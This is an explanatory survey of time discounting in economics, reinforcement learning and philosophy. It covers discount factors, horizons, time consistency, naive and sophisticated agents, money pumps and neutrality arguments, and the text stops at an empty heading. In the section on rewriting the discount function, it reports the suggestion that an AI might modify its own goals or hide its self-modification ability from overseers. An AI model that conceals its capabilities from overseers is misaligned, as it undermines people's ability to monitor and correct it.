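# Time preference and discounting of future outcomes in artificial agents

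## Discounted value and the terms used for it

Time preference is the tendency to care more about sooner outcomes than later ones. Discounting expresses this tendency mathematically by giving later outcomes less weight in a sum. Economists use discounting to study saving and public investment, philosophers ask whether it is justified, and computer scientists build it into agents that learn from rewards. Any artificial agent that plans needs some rule for weighting outcomes at different times, even if the rule weights all times equally.

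Suppose an agent must choose between two branches at a fork. The left branch gives 10 points at once, and the right branch gives nothing for four steps and then 200 points. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) uses this example to show that the choice depends on how the agent discounts as well as on the rewards. An agent that multiplies a reward's weight by 0.5 for each step of delay values the right branch at 12.5 points and turns right. An agent with the same information and rewards that multiplies by 0.4 instead values it at 5.12 points and turns left. The choice switches at a multiplier of about 0.47.

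Greater patience can lead an agent away from the branch with the bigger prize. In another fork from the same paper, the left branch again pays 10 at once, while the right branch pays nothing, then 50, then takes 50 away. With a multiplier below about 0.28, the agent goes left because it discounts the delayed 50 heavily. Between about 0.28 and 0.72, it goes right. Above that, it goes left again because the later loss cancels most of the gain.

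The points in these examples are rewards. A reward is a number that measures how good the outcome at one moment is for the agent, before any weighting by time. Economists usually call this utility. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The evaluation time is the moment from which the agent compares policies. A reward's delay is the time from that moment until the reward arrives. A discount function D(t) gives the weight of a reward after a delay t, with D(0) = 1.

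If the weight is multiplied by the same number at every step, that number is the discount factor. Computer scientists write it γ and economists often write it δ. The discount rate is the proportional fall in weight per unit of time, so a factor of 0.99 per step means a rate of about 1% per step. A high factor therefore means a low rate, but some reinforcement learning textbooks call γ itself the "discount rate".

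### Samuelson's sum

Early economists gave many reasons why people favour the present. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, trace the subject to John Rae, who in 1834 wrote about self-restraint, the wish to leave something to one's heirs, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of a pleasure close at hand. Paul Samuelson's five-page article "A Note on Measurement of Utility" (1937) compressed all of this into one number. In the form that economists now use, a person at time t values a stream of consumption c as

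Uₜ = D(0)u(cₜ) + D(1)u(cₜ₊₁) + D(2)u(cₜ₊₂) + …, with D(k) = 1/(1 + ρ)ᵏ.

This is the discounted-utility model, where u(c) is the utility of consuming c in one period, ρ is the discount rate, and 1/(1 + ρ) is the discount factor.

Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure utility and used choices over time to do so. He imagined a person who receives a sum of money at the start of a period and spends it over the period, while the unspent part earns interest at a rate r. He assumed that this person maximises the integral of U(x)e^(−πt), where x is the flow of spending and π is the discount rate. The marginal utility of spending must then be proportional to e^((π − r)t), so an observer who sees the spending pattern and knows both rates can infer the utility function. The same formula suggested to Samuelson an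 experiment for finding π. Spending stays level exactly when the interest rate equals the discount rate, so one would look for the interest rate at which that happens.

Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises a discounted sum of utility, and he denied that the sum had any connection with welfare. He also worried that it treats satisfaction at each moment as independent of consumption at every other moment. In 1952 he pointed out that the wine he drank yesterday affects how he would trade wine against milk today. Frederick and colleagues add that the sum leaves no room for a preference between a steady life and a turbulent one if both have the same discounted total. Economists still adopted the model, largely because it was simple and resembled compound interest, according to Frederick and colleagues.

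Samuelson's warning applies differently to an artificial agent. A designer can build a program whose objective is a discounted sum, and the model then describes that objective correctly by construction, though the sum may not capture what the designer wanted.

### The return in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, using the rewards it receives. Its central quantity, the return, has the same form as Samuelson's sum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as

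Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t. That reward gets full weight, so the count of delays starts from the first reward the action can bring.

Designers often set γ below 1 for reasons that have little to do with impatience. If a task never ends and gives one point per step, the undiscounted sum is infinite and cannot be used to rank policies. With γ below 1 and rewards within fixed limits, the sum is finite. Discounting also helps a program learn values. The return satisfies Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, so the program can estimate the value of one situation from its estimate for the next. When it updates all its estimates this way, using a correct model of the task, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and the estimates converge. Discounting is not needed for these purposes when a task has a fixed end, and *Optimization, Optimal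 Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) allows γ = 1 in that case.

Designers also tune γ for performance. Samiei and colleagues trained simple agents to collect 40 equal rewards on a grid and tried ten values of γ, from 0.5 to 1. Agents with γ = 0.938 did best when the rewards lay in two tight clusters, and the best value rose to 0.969 when the rewards were further apart. Agents with γ = 1, which gave all later rewards full weight, did not do best, even though the experimenters scored agents on how much they collected. The γ in a training program is therefore weak evidence of how much its designer thinks the future matters.

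### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step, the weight of a reward falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 steps. The effective horizon, roughly how far ahead outcomes still affect the agent's choices, is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps. This is the sum of all the weights, 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, so a reward of one point per step forever is worth as much to this agent as 100 points received immediately.

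Rewards beyond the effective horizon can still decide a choice if they are large enough. When γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon of 100 steps. A reward of 1,000 points after 500 steps is worth about 6.6 points now, more than 5 points at once. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more strictly, as the smallest number of steps that leaves no more than a chosen share of the total weight beyond it. For γ = 0.99, this horizon is 299 steps if the share is 5% and 459 if it is 1%.

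All these figures are in steps, and the length of a step depends on the task. In examples from *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026), a factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 trading days for a portfolio adjusted daily, and a factor of 0.95 gives 20 weeks for one adjusted weekly. A robot that acts ten times a second would cover 100 steps in ten seconds. If its engineers doubled the number of steps per second without changing γ, they would halve its horizon in seconds. To keep the same discounting per second, they would have to replace γ with its square root.

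The "time horizon" that evaluators use to rate AI systems measures ability and is unrelated to the effective horizon. It is the length of the tasks a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. A system could complete tasks that take a person days and still give almost no weight to anything that happens after the task ends.

### Three shapes of discounting

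A constant discount factor γ gives exponential discounting, D(t) = γᵗ, in which each further step removes the same proportion of the remaining weight. The most common form of hyperbolic discounting is D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means faster discounting. The proportion lost per step is high at first and then declines. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, introduced by the economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968, sets D(0) = 1 and D(t) = βδᵗ for every later step, with β below 1. The factor β reduces the weight of all later outcomes by the same proportion, and δ discounts them exponentially. The extra weight this gives to immediate outcomes is called present bias.

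The table compares the weights for γ = 0.99, k = 0.01, and β = 0.7 with δ = 0.99.

| Delay in steps | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Quasi-hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.633 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0.256 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.167 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.091 | 0.00003 |

The exponential and hyperbolic columns start almost identical, but after 1,000 steps the hyperbolic weight is about 2,000 times as large. The hyperbolic weights also add up to infinity if the future has no end, so they have no counterpart to the rule 1/(1 − γ). Both non-exponential shapes can make an agent abandon a larger, later reward as a smaller, earlier one gets closer, because the ratio between the weights on the two rewards changes as they approach.

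Economists and psychologists adopted the hyperbolic discount function because it seemed to fit people's choices. In a 1981 study that Frederick and colleagues describe, Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want in a month, in a year or in ten years in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100, which imply average annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

The evidence for declining discount rates is more mixed than those figures suggest. Frederick and colleagues compared many studies and, after excluding those with horizons of a year or less, found no evidence that rates kept falling. A drop confined to the near future fits the quasi-hyperbolic shape better than the hyperbolic one. Daniel Read (2001) offered a different explanation. He measured how people discounted over 24 months and over the three eight-month intervals that make up that period. The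 rates were about equal across the three intervals, but together they produced more discounting than the single 24-month interval. Part of the apparent decline may therefore come from the length of the interval, an effect that no discount function can represent.

### Other reasons to give later outcomes less weight

Pure time preference means caring less about an outcome only because it is later, and an agent can favour the sooner outcome without it. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence and reserve "time preference" for the preference for immediate over delayed utility.

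An agent may discount later rewards because of risk rather than time preference. If there is a 1% chance at each step that the task ends and all later rewards are lost, a reward t steps away arrives with probability 0.99ᵗ. An agent with no time preference will then choose as if its discount factor γ were 0.99.

Returns on investment are another reason to prefer money sooner. Someone who can turn 100 units of money into 105 by next year should prefer 100 now to 103 then, however much they care about next year. Such returns are also relevant when governments choose a discount rate for public projects. Spackman (2016) describes two long-standing approaches. One requires a public investment to earn at least what the money would have earned if invested privately. The other starts from how much the present population cares about the welfare of later people, and how much less an extra unit of income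 will be worth to those people if they are richer.

That last consideration, growing wealth, enters the Ramsey rule, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the rate for discounting consumption, g is the growth rate of consumption per head, and η measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people grow richer. The δ in this formula is the rate of pure time preference, which is close to 0, unlike the discount factor δ in the quasi-hyperbolic formula, which is close to 1. In HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis*, the first term is a broader "utility discount rate", of which pure time preference is one component.

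With illustrative values of δ = 1%, η = 1.5 and g = 2% a year, r = 1% + 1.5 × 2% = 4%, and 100 units of consumption in 50 years count for about 14 units today. Three of the four percentage points come from growth, so if δ falls to zero, r is still 3% and the 100 units count for about 23. If consumption were instead shrinking by 1% a year, the original δ and η would give r = −0.5%, and an extra unit would count for more later than now.

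Heal, in *Discounting*, separates the pure rate of time preference, which applies to utility, from the consumption discount rate, which applies to goods. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2017), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed over 200 experts and found that most do not follow the simple Ramsey rule when they propose a discount rate for public projects.

The same separation matters when choosing γ for an artificial agent, because γ multiplies reward, which corresponds to utility. If the reward function already gives less credit for an extra unit when the agent has plenty, lowering γ to allow for growth would count the growth twice. Risk can be counted twice in the same way. If the agent's model of its environment already includes a 1% chance of shutdown per step, and the designer also sets γ = 0.99 to allow for that chance, the combined factor is about 0.98 and the effective horizon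 drops from 100 steps to about 50.

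## When an agent keeps to its earlier plans

An agent with the hyperbolic discount function D(t) = 1/(1 + t), where t counts days, prefers 10 points today to 15 points tomorrow, because the later reward is worth only 15/2 = 7.5 to it now. But it values 10 points in ten days at 10/11 ≈ 0.91 and 15 points in eleven days at 15/12 = 1.25, so it plans to wait for the larger reward. If it applies the same function again on the tenth day, it will take the 10 points after all, even though the rewards are the same and it has learned nothing new.

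The agent prefers the 15 points until one day before the smaller reward is due, when it values both rewards at 5 points. On the day itself it switches to the 10 points, which is a preference reversal. An exponential agent never switches, because it compares 10 with 15γ however far away the rewards are. It waits if γ is above two thirds and takes the 10 points if γ is below that.

An agent is time-consistent if the plan it judges best at one time is the one it still judges best later, provided it has learned nothing new. Dropping a picnic because the forecast has changed therefore does not make an agent inconsistent.

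### Consistency, stationarity and invariance

The reversal above combines two comparisons made on day 0 with an assumption about how the agent will judge on day 10. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates these into three properties, each of which requires an agent's ranking of two dated rewards to stay the same under a different kind of shift.

| Property | When the agent judges | When the two rewards arrive |
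|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Unchanged | Both move by the same amount |
| Time invariance | Moves | Both move by the same amount as the judgement |
| Time consistency | Moves | Unchanged |

Under stationarity, an agent's choice between two dated rewards depends only on their sizes and the gap between the dates. An agent satisfies time invariance if it applies the same rule at every evaluation time, counting delays from that time.

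Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose an agent has stationary and time-invariant preferences, and on day 0 it is indifferent between 10 points on day 3 and 12 points on day 5. By time invariance, on day 10 it is indifferent between 10 points on day 13 and 12 points on day 15. By stationarity, it remains indifferent on day 10 if both rewards are moved ten days earlier. It therefore ranks the original pair the same way on day 10 as on day 0, as time consistency requires. (The definitions are formal, so it does not matter that the original dates have passed.) The other two cases follow by similar steps.

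The hyperbolic agent is inconsistent because its answers on day 0 break stationarity and it applies the same function afresh on day 10. An agent that breaks both stationarity and time invariance can still keep to its plans. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) describes a man who looks forward to champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday. Moving the champagne by a week would change how much he wants it, but he can give his birthday the same importance in June as in September. The essay *Time consistency and stationarity* concludes from such cases that time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

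In the opposite case, an agent's preferences are stationary at every moment but its discounting rule changes. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that can have 100 points at step 3 or 110 points at step 4. At step 0 its discount factor is 0.95, so it values the later reward as much as 104.5 points at step 3 and plans to wait. At step 1 its factor has dropped to 0.75, so the later reward is worth only 82.5 points at step 3 and the agent prefers the earlier one, although it discounts exponentially at both steps.

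Halevy measured all three properties in first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student completed lists of choices between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 paid a week later, and made similar choices with $10. In one list the earlier payment was immediate, and in another it was four weeks away. Four weeks later the students chose again between an immediate payment and one a week later. Comparing a student's two original lists shows whether the preferences are stationary. The student is time-consistent if the choices made four weeks later match those in the original list for payments in four weeks.

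More than half of the students in Halevy's study were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students did have stationary preferences, so present bias cannot explain why they changed their minds. The main analysis covered 117 students, who were paid for either their early or their late choices, at random. Because students might have repeated their early answers to hedge against that lottery, Halevy ran another version that paid only for the later choices. The results were similar among the 59 students analyzed. The delays were only a week and the sums were small, so the proportions may not hold for larger decisions. Still, the study undermines the common practice of predicting that people will abandon their plans because their choices between near and distant rewards, all made on a single day, show a reversal. That prediction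 follows only if people apply the same rule on later days.

### Why a constant discount factor is special

Strotz asked which discount functions let a person confirm an earlier plan each time he reconsiders it. He imagined someone with a fixed stock of goods to consume between now and some final date. He assumed that the weight on each moment's utility depends only on how far away that moment is, which amounts to time invariance.

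The best plan spreads consumption so that an extra unit would add the same discounted utility at every date. Otherwise the person could do better by moving a unit from one date to another. If the weight falls by 5% between two dates, an extra unit must add about 5% more undiscounted utility at the later one. In continuous time, marginal utility must rise along the plan at exactly the proportional rate at which the weight falls.

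Now suppose that the person reconsiders after a year. The same condition applies to the rest of the plan, but every delay is a year shorter. The old plan still meets the condition only if the weight falls at the same proportional rate at the shorter delays as at the original ones. For the plan to meet the condition whenever the person reconsiders, that rate must be the same at all delays. Only exponential discount functions, D(t) = kᵗ, have this property.

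Strotz also illustrated this with calendar years. With a constant discount factor, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1956 as it is in 1957, so a 1956 decision about how to divide consumption between those years still looks right a year later.

The result gives no reason to prefer one discount factor to another. An agent with a factor of 0.1 is extremely short-sighted and an agent with a factor of 1 gives equal weight to all times, but both pass the test for never departing from a plan.

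### Weights that change with the agent's age

Strotz's theorem covers agents that weigh rewards by delay alone. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow the discount function to change as the agent gets older. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

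dₖ(t) = αₖ d₁(t) for every step t from k onwards.

In words, the agent's weights at any later step must be its original weights for the same dates, all multiplied by one common number.

If the agent multiplies every weight by the same positive number, the value of every policy is multiplied by that number too, so the ranking of policies stays the same. To prove the converse, suppose that the ratio between the weights on two dates changes as the agent ages. One can then build a task that offers a choice between a reward at the first date and a different reward at the second, with sizes chosen so that the old ratio favours one and the new ratio favours the other. In that task, the agent will change its plan.

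Strotz's result is a special case. If weights depend only on delay and their ratios must stay the same as the agent ages, each extra step of delay must multiply the weight by the same number. If weights can depend on more than delay, many other functions also preserve these ratios. A designer can choose any list of weights for future dates, provided the agent keeps using that list. For example, the weights can follow a power law in the agent's age, which makes its effective horizon grow as it gets older. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) finds a similar structure for a group, whose preferences are time-consistent but neither stationary nor time-invariant.

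Under this theorem, an agent that counts all rewards equally up to step 1,000 and ignores later ones is consistent, because its cutoff is fixed. If the agent instead always counts the next 1,000 steps equally and ignores everything after them, it is inconsistent, because at each step it begins to count a reward that it previously ignored.

Lattimore and Hutter use a moving window of this kind to show how badly an inconsistent agent can do. At each step the agent can wait or collect a reward, and once it collects, it gets nothing more. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on towards 1. The agent counts only the current step and the next one. At the first step it waits because 2/3 is more than 1/2, and at the second it waits because 3/4 is more than 2/3. It always plans to collect at the next step but never does, so its total reward is zero. An exponential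 agent with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step, because 0.81 × 3/4 ≈ 0.61 is the highest discounted value available from the start.

Many game-playing programs also search a fixed number of moves ahead and so use a moving window. Lattimore and Hutter note that these programs seem rarely to be seriously inconsistent, probably because most strategic games do not give rewards in this way.

Small departures from consistency cause small losses. Lattimore and Hutter define the loss as the value of the agent's original plan minus the value of what it goes on to do, both measured from its first evaluation time. They bound this loss by adding up how much the discount weights change from each step to the next and the difference between the first and last sets of weights. The sum stops at a step after which the remaining rewards are negligible. Rounding errors in a computer's discount factor and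 cutting off a consistent discount function far enough ahead therefore do little harm.

However, the bound grows as the changes accumulate. Lattimore and Hutter construct a task in which any two sets of weights differ by a small amount δ, yet the loss over t steps is close to tδ. A slight drift in an agent's weights could therefore cause negligible loss over ten steps but a large loss over ten thousand.

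### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

When an agent's preferences conflict over time, its behaviour depends on what it expects to choose later and whether it can hold itself to a plan, as well as on its discount function and rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows this with an agent deciding whether to join a gym.

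Buying a membership costs 1 point. At the next step the agent can go home for 0 points or exercise for −16, and if it exercises, it enjoys a benefit of 30 one step later. It can also go home at the start without buying anything. The discount function is again D(t) = 1/(1 + t). From the start, buying a membership and then exercising is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

That is better than going home, which is worth 0. Once the agent has bought the membership, the −16 for exercising is no longer discounted and the benefit of 30 is one step away. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

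A naive agent makes the best plan by its current weights and assumes that it will follow that plan. It buys the membership, reconsiders, and goes home, so it loses 1 point. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would not exercise after buying the membership, so it goes home at the start and gets 0. A resolute agent keeps its initial preferences. It buys the membership and exercises, which is worth 1 by those preferences.

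Skalse and Abate prove that all three definitions select the same policies when discounting is exponential. Under other discount functions, "the optimal policy" has no single meaning, which makes it harder to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. A resolute agent may have to act differently in the same situation depending on how long ago it started, so it needs a clock or a memory. Naive and sophisticated agents never need either in tasks that are certain to end.

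Strotz had already written that a person who notices the conflict can either bind himself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. Someone who does not notice it tends to become what Strotz called a spendthrift.

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) shows this kind of conflict in a working planner. AIμ is a theoretical agent that knows exactly how its environment works and maximises expected discounted reward. The researchers approximated it with a search procedure that simulates many possible futures, up to ten steps ahead in most runs. At every step the agent could take 4 points immediately and return to the start, or move along a path that gave nothing until the sixth move and then gave 1,000 points. Each run lasted 200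 steps.

Exponential agents never departed from their plans. Those with γ of 0.4 or less always took the 4 points and collected 792 in total, while those with γ of 0.6 or more always followed the path and collected 33,000. At γ = 0.5 the agent switched erratically between the two, probably because they were so close in value that search errors determined its choice. An agent whose horizon grew with age took the small rewards for about 100 steps and later moved to the path. The researchers counted no inconsistent actions in that case either, since a change in behavior that was already part of the plan does not break it.

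One hyperbolic agent, with the discounting parameter κ set to 1.8, procrastinated for the whole run. At every step, it planned to take 4 points now and set off along the path at the next step. It departed from its plan at all 200 steps and ended with 792 points.

Lamont and colleagues report that agents with κ above 1.8 were far-sighted in this experiment, but in their formula a larger κ means steeper discounting. By the same formula, an agent would start to put off the path in this way when κ is about 8. The behaviour fits the theory, but the reported threshold of 1.8 is unreliable.

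### An agent as a series of players

A sophisticated agent has to predict its later choices, which depend in turn on its predictions of still later ones. Game theory can address this by treating the agent at each time step as a separate player, who chooses one action and judges the outcome by the agent's weights at that step. A policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if no player, in any situation, would gain by changing only its own action.

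Lattimore and Hutter proved that such an equilibrium always exists under their general conditions. In the task with the growing reward, the agent with a two-step window has exactly two equilibria. In one it is willing to collect at every odd step, and in the other at every even step. Under the even-step equilibrium, it waits once and then collects 2/3, because it expects that the next player, its own later self, would wait and leave it with no reward inside its window. Without this prediction, it would keep waiting and earn zero.

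The equilibria give different rewards, 1/2 and 2/3, and in general there is no way to determine which one the players will follow. Here the player at step 1 moves first and can secure the better result for itself. Lattimore and Hutter treat the lack of a unique solution as a further reason to build agents with consistent discount functions.

Gan and colleagues studied agents that discount exponentially at each step but with a factor that changes from step to step. In one example, the factor is 0.1 at the start and 0.8 afterwards. An agent with a constant factor of 0.1 would stay where it is, and one with a constant factor of 0.8 would move to a state that gives no points at first. The agent with the changing factor knows at the start that its later self will make that move, and at that point it cares little about what comes later. In equilibrium, it therefore chooses an action that neither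 constant-factor agent would choose, taking 4 points immediately and moving to a third state that gives 3 points at every step.

To construct an equilibrium, Gan and colleagues assume that the discount factor approaches a limit at which the best policy is essentially unique. All players from some step T onwards then have the same best policy. The algorithm fixes that policy and works backwards from T to the first step, choosing each player's best action given what later players will do.

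Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given first action belongs to any equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can answer every case in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. This holds even when the discount factor stays constant until step T and then drops to zero. The problem is hard because a few digits can describe an enormous T, and it is no longer hard when T is small. If the factor never changes, an algorithm can find an optimal policy in polynomial time. Gan and colleagues also give a method for finding approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a chosen small amount by deviating. Its running time depends on how quickly the discount factor settles.

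### Whether inconsistency is irrational

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) argue in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* that an agent can be rational in the economist's sense without having consistent preferences over time, contrary to what writers on advanced AI often assume. Economists call an agent rational if it can compare any two options, its preferences are not circular, and it chooses what it most prefers. These conditions apply to its preferences at one time. Two people can disagree without either being irrational, and Miller and Yampolskiy say the same of an agent and its later self.

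They also claim that a general AI would "almost certainly" be inconsistent if its utility function emerged unpredictably from its code, because most ways of discounting are inconsistent. This claim is weaker, because the number of possible functions of each kind shows little about which kind training tends to produce, and many designers build a constant discount factor into their programs. The other possibilities they consider are that an AI adopts human preferences, including any inconsistencies, and that programmers choose the function deliberately.

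A common objection to inconsistent preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off for certain. Suppose the agent from the start of this section owns a right to 10 points on day 10. On day 0 a trader offers to exchange this for 15 points on day 11, for a fee of 0.1 points. The agent accepts, because the exchange is worth about 0.34 to it. On day 10 the trader offers the 10 points back for a fee of 1 point, and the agent accepts again, because it prefers 9 points now to 15 tomorrow. It ends with what it had at the beginning, less a fee on day 0 and another on day 10, so it is worse off under any positive weights.

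Only a naive agent loses from these trades. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would sell the 15 points back, so it declines the first exchange. A resolute agent accepts the first exchange and refuses the second. The naive agent's mistake is a false belief about what it will do on day 10, and correcting that belief stops the loss without changing its preferences. Strotz similarly saw nothing "patently irrational" in a person whose plans conflict over time, as long as the person takes the conflict into account.

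Being able to borrow and lend can also protect the agent. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that an agent able to do both at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially, however it discounts utility. If the points were money and the interest rate were 1% a day, the agent could borrow about 14.85 on day 10 against the 15 due the next day, so it would have no reason to accept 9. The pump therefore works only with rewards that the agent cannot trade freely.

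Even when a money pump works, it does not show that an agent should discount exponentially, because an agent with a fixed deadline is also safe from these trades, as is any other agent that satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The pump is not an argument against impatience either. An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 would always take 10 points over 15 points a day later, and the trader could not use that preference to bring it back to its starting position at a loss.

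In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a properly forward-looking person is necessarily time-inconsistent. They reason that such a person cares about the utility of each moment and also about his overall well-being in every future period, which includes his enjoyment or dread at that time of what is still to come.

For example, suppose that well-being today is today's utility plus 0.45 times tomorrow's well-being, 0.45² times the next day's well-being, and so on. Utility in two days counts directly through well-being on that day, with weight 0.45² = 0.2025. It also counts through tomorrow's well-being, which adds 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, for a total weight of 0.405. By the same reasoning, utility in three days has weight 0.3645. The weights are 1, 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645 and so on, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.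 The agent is present-biased even though its concern for future well-being declines by a constant factor. If it cared directly only about the next day's well-being, its discounting would be exponential.

### Rewriting the discount function

An artificial agent might be able to remove its inconsistency by changing its own code. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an inconsistent agent has a motive to do so. By its present weights, some of the choices that it will make later are mistakes, and it can prevent them by changing what its later self wants. They consider an agent with weights 1/(1 + t) and propose that it replace them with

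1/(1 + t + m),

where t is still the delay from the current moment and m is the time since the rewrite. A reward's delay plus the time since the rewrite is just its distance from the day of the rewrite. The new rule therefore gives each date a permanent weight, the one it had on that day. This satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition with αₖ = 1, so the agent is now consistent.

In the example with 10 points on day 10 and 15 points on day 11, an agent that rewrites itself on day 0 still compares 10/11 with 15/12 on day 10. The rewrite has made it a resolute agent, so it waits for the 15 points as it had planned.

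The drawback of this consistency is that the day of the rewrite becomes a permanent reference point for everything the agent does. If the agent can have 10 points immediately or 15 the next day, it takes the 10 on day 0, is indifferent on day 1, and waits for the 15 from day 2 onwards. Its weight on the next day relative to the current one is 0.5 on day 0, about 0.92 on day 10 and about 0.99 on day 100. The agent grows more patient only because more time has passed since the rewrite, even if nothing else has changed.

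Two agents with identical code and goals can disagree for the same reason. Suppose one rewrites itself on day 0 and the other on day 10, and on day 10 each can take 10 points immediately or 15 the next day. The agent that rewrote itself on day 0 waits, while the other takes the 10 points. The weights an agent freezes and then keeps to depend on when it gains the ability to change its code. Under exponential discounting, the date of the rewrite makes no difference, because freezing the weights leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

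The agent would also have no reason to adopt exponential discounting when it rewrites itself. An exponential function would give its later self different priorities from its current ones, and the agent would see that as a loss under its present discount weights. Self-modification of this kind makes an agent consistent but leaves its discounting hyperbolic.

Whether an agent would make the change depends on more than its discount function. A naive agent expects to follow its plan, so it sees no reason to change. Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons why even an agent that recognises the problem might not make the change. Its designers may have blocked changes to its goals, or it may intrinsically dislike such changes. It may have other ways to constrain its later self, such as limiting that self's resources or intelligence. It may want to hide from its overseers that it can modify itself,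 or it may have something more urgent to do first.

In Galperti and Strulovici's account, an agent may care about its later well-being as its later self will judge it. Rewriting that self would then change part of what the agent cares about, so the motive for a rewrite is less straightforward than when the agent cares only about rewards on particular dates.

To apply the rewritten rule, the agent must also track how much time has passed since the rewrite. Miller and Yampolskiy note that relativity makes this ambiguous if the agent sends copies of itself on fast journeys through space. If less time has passed for a returning copy than for the original, the copy would have a smaller m and so would discount the near future more steeply. They recommend that programmers who can choose an AI's utility function give it time-consistent preferences, so that they don't also have to align the AI with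 its own later self.

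## Whether later outcomes should count for less

Time consistency does not settle how much the future should count, and over long periods the discount rate matters a great deal. If pure time preference reduces an outcome's weight by 0.1% a year, an outcome 100 years away keeps about 90% of its weight. At 1.5% a year, it keeps about 22%. For an outcome 500 years away, the figures are about 61% and 0.05%.

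Most defenders of temporal neutrality take it to imply a discount rate of zero for delay itself. They can still give less weight to a later outcome because it may never happen or because richer people will receive it. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* traces the view from Spinoza and Adam Smith to Henry Sidgwick, and then to John Rawls, who held in 1971 that whether something comes earlier or later is not a rational ground for caring more or less about it.

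Sidgwick and Rawls wrote about how one person should plan a life, while Ramsey applied the idea to whole generations. In his 1928 paper on saving, he called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. He may not have fully believed this. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, quote another passage where he says that he saw time in perspective, as he saw space, and that the eventual death of everything had almost no present value "at compound discount".

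### The argument from arbitrariness

Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, introduces the main argument for neutrality with an invented character, Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than the same operation with anaesthetic on a Monday, although pain feels no different to him on Mondays. Most people think that something is wrong with this preference. Applied to distance in time instead of days of the week, the argument runs as follows:

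1. A rational agent's preferences do not respond to arbitrary differences.
2. How far away an outcome is in time is an arbitrary difference.
3. An agent with pure time preference responds to how far away outcomes are.
4. Therefore pure time preference is irrational.

Podgorski, following the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, calls a difference arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. The third statement is therefore true by definition, so critics have to reject one of the first two.

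Parfit supported the claim about distance with a case like Garfield's, in which someone does not care about pain on future Tuesdays but knows that Tuesdays are not special. Parfit objected partly that this person's concern does not depend on anything in the pain itself. Podgorski replies that this cannot be the whole problem. Parents care more about a pain because it is their child's, which is also a fact outside the pain, and few people think them irrational.

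The past creates a harder problem for neutralists. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* (Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient who wakes up in hospital and can't remember whether a painful operation has already happened or is about to. Most people would prefer it to be over, even if the past operation was much more painful than the future one would be. Many philosophers consider this preference rational but reject a preference for near pleasures over distant ones. They therefore have to explain why it matters whether a pain is past or future, but not how far in the future it is.

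Some philosophers answer that past and future differ fundamentally. Thoroughgoing neutralists reject both caring less about the distant future and caring less about the past, and have tried to show that preferring pain to be in the past depends on irrelevant features. They suggested, for example, that people have this preference only about their own lives, or only about pleasures and pains. Experiments by Preston Greene and others, which Latham and colleagues cite, found neither pattern, so the case against caring less about the past is weaker than neutralists had hoped. An agent choosing what to do can leave that dispute aside, because none of its options changes the past, but it still has to decide how much distance into the future matters.

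### Whether a preference needs a reason

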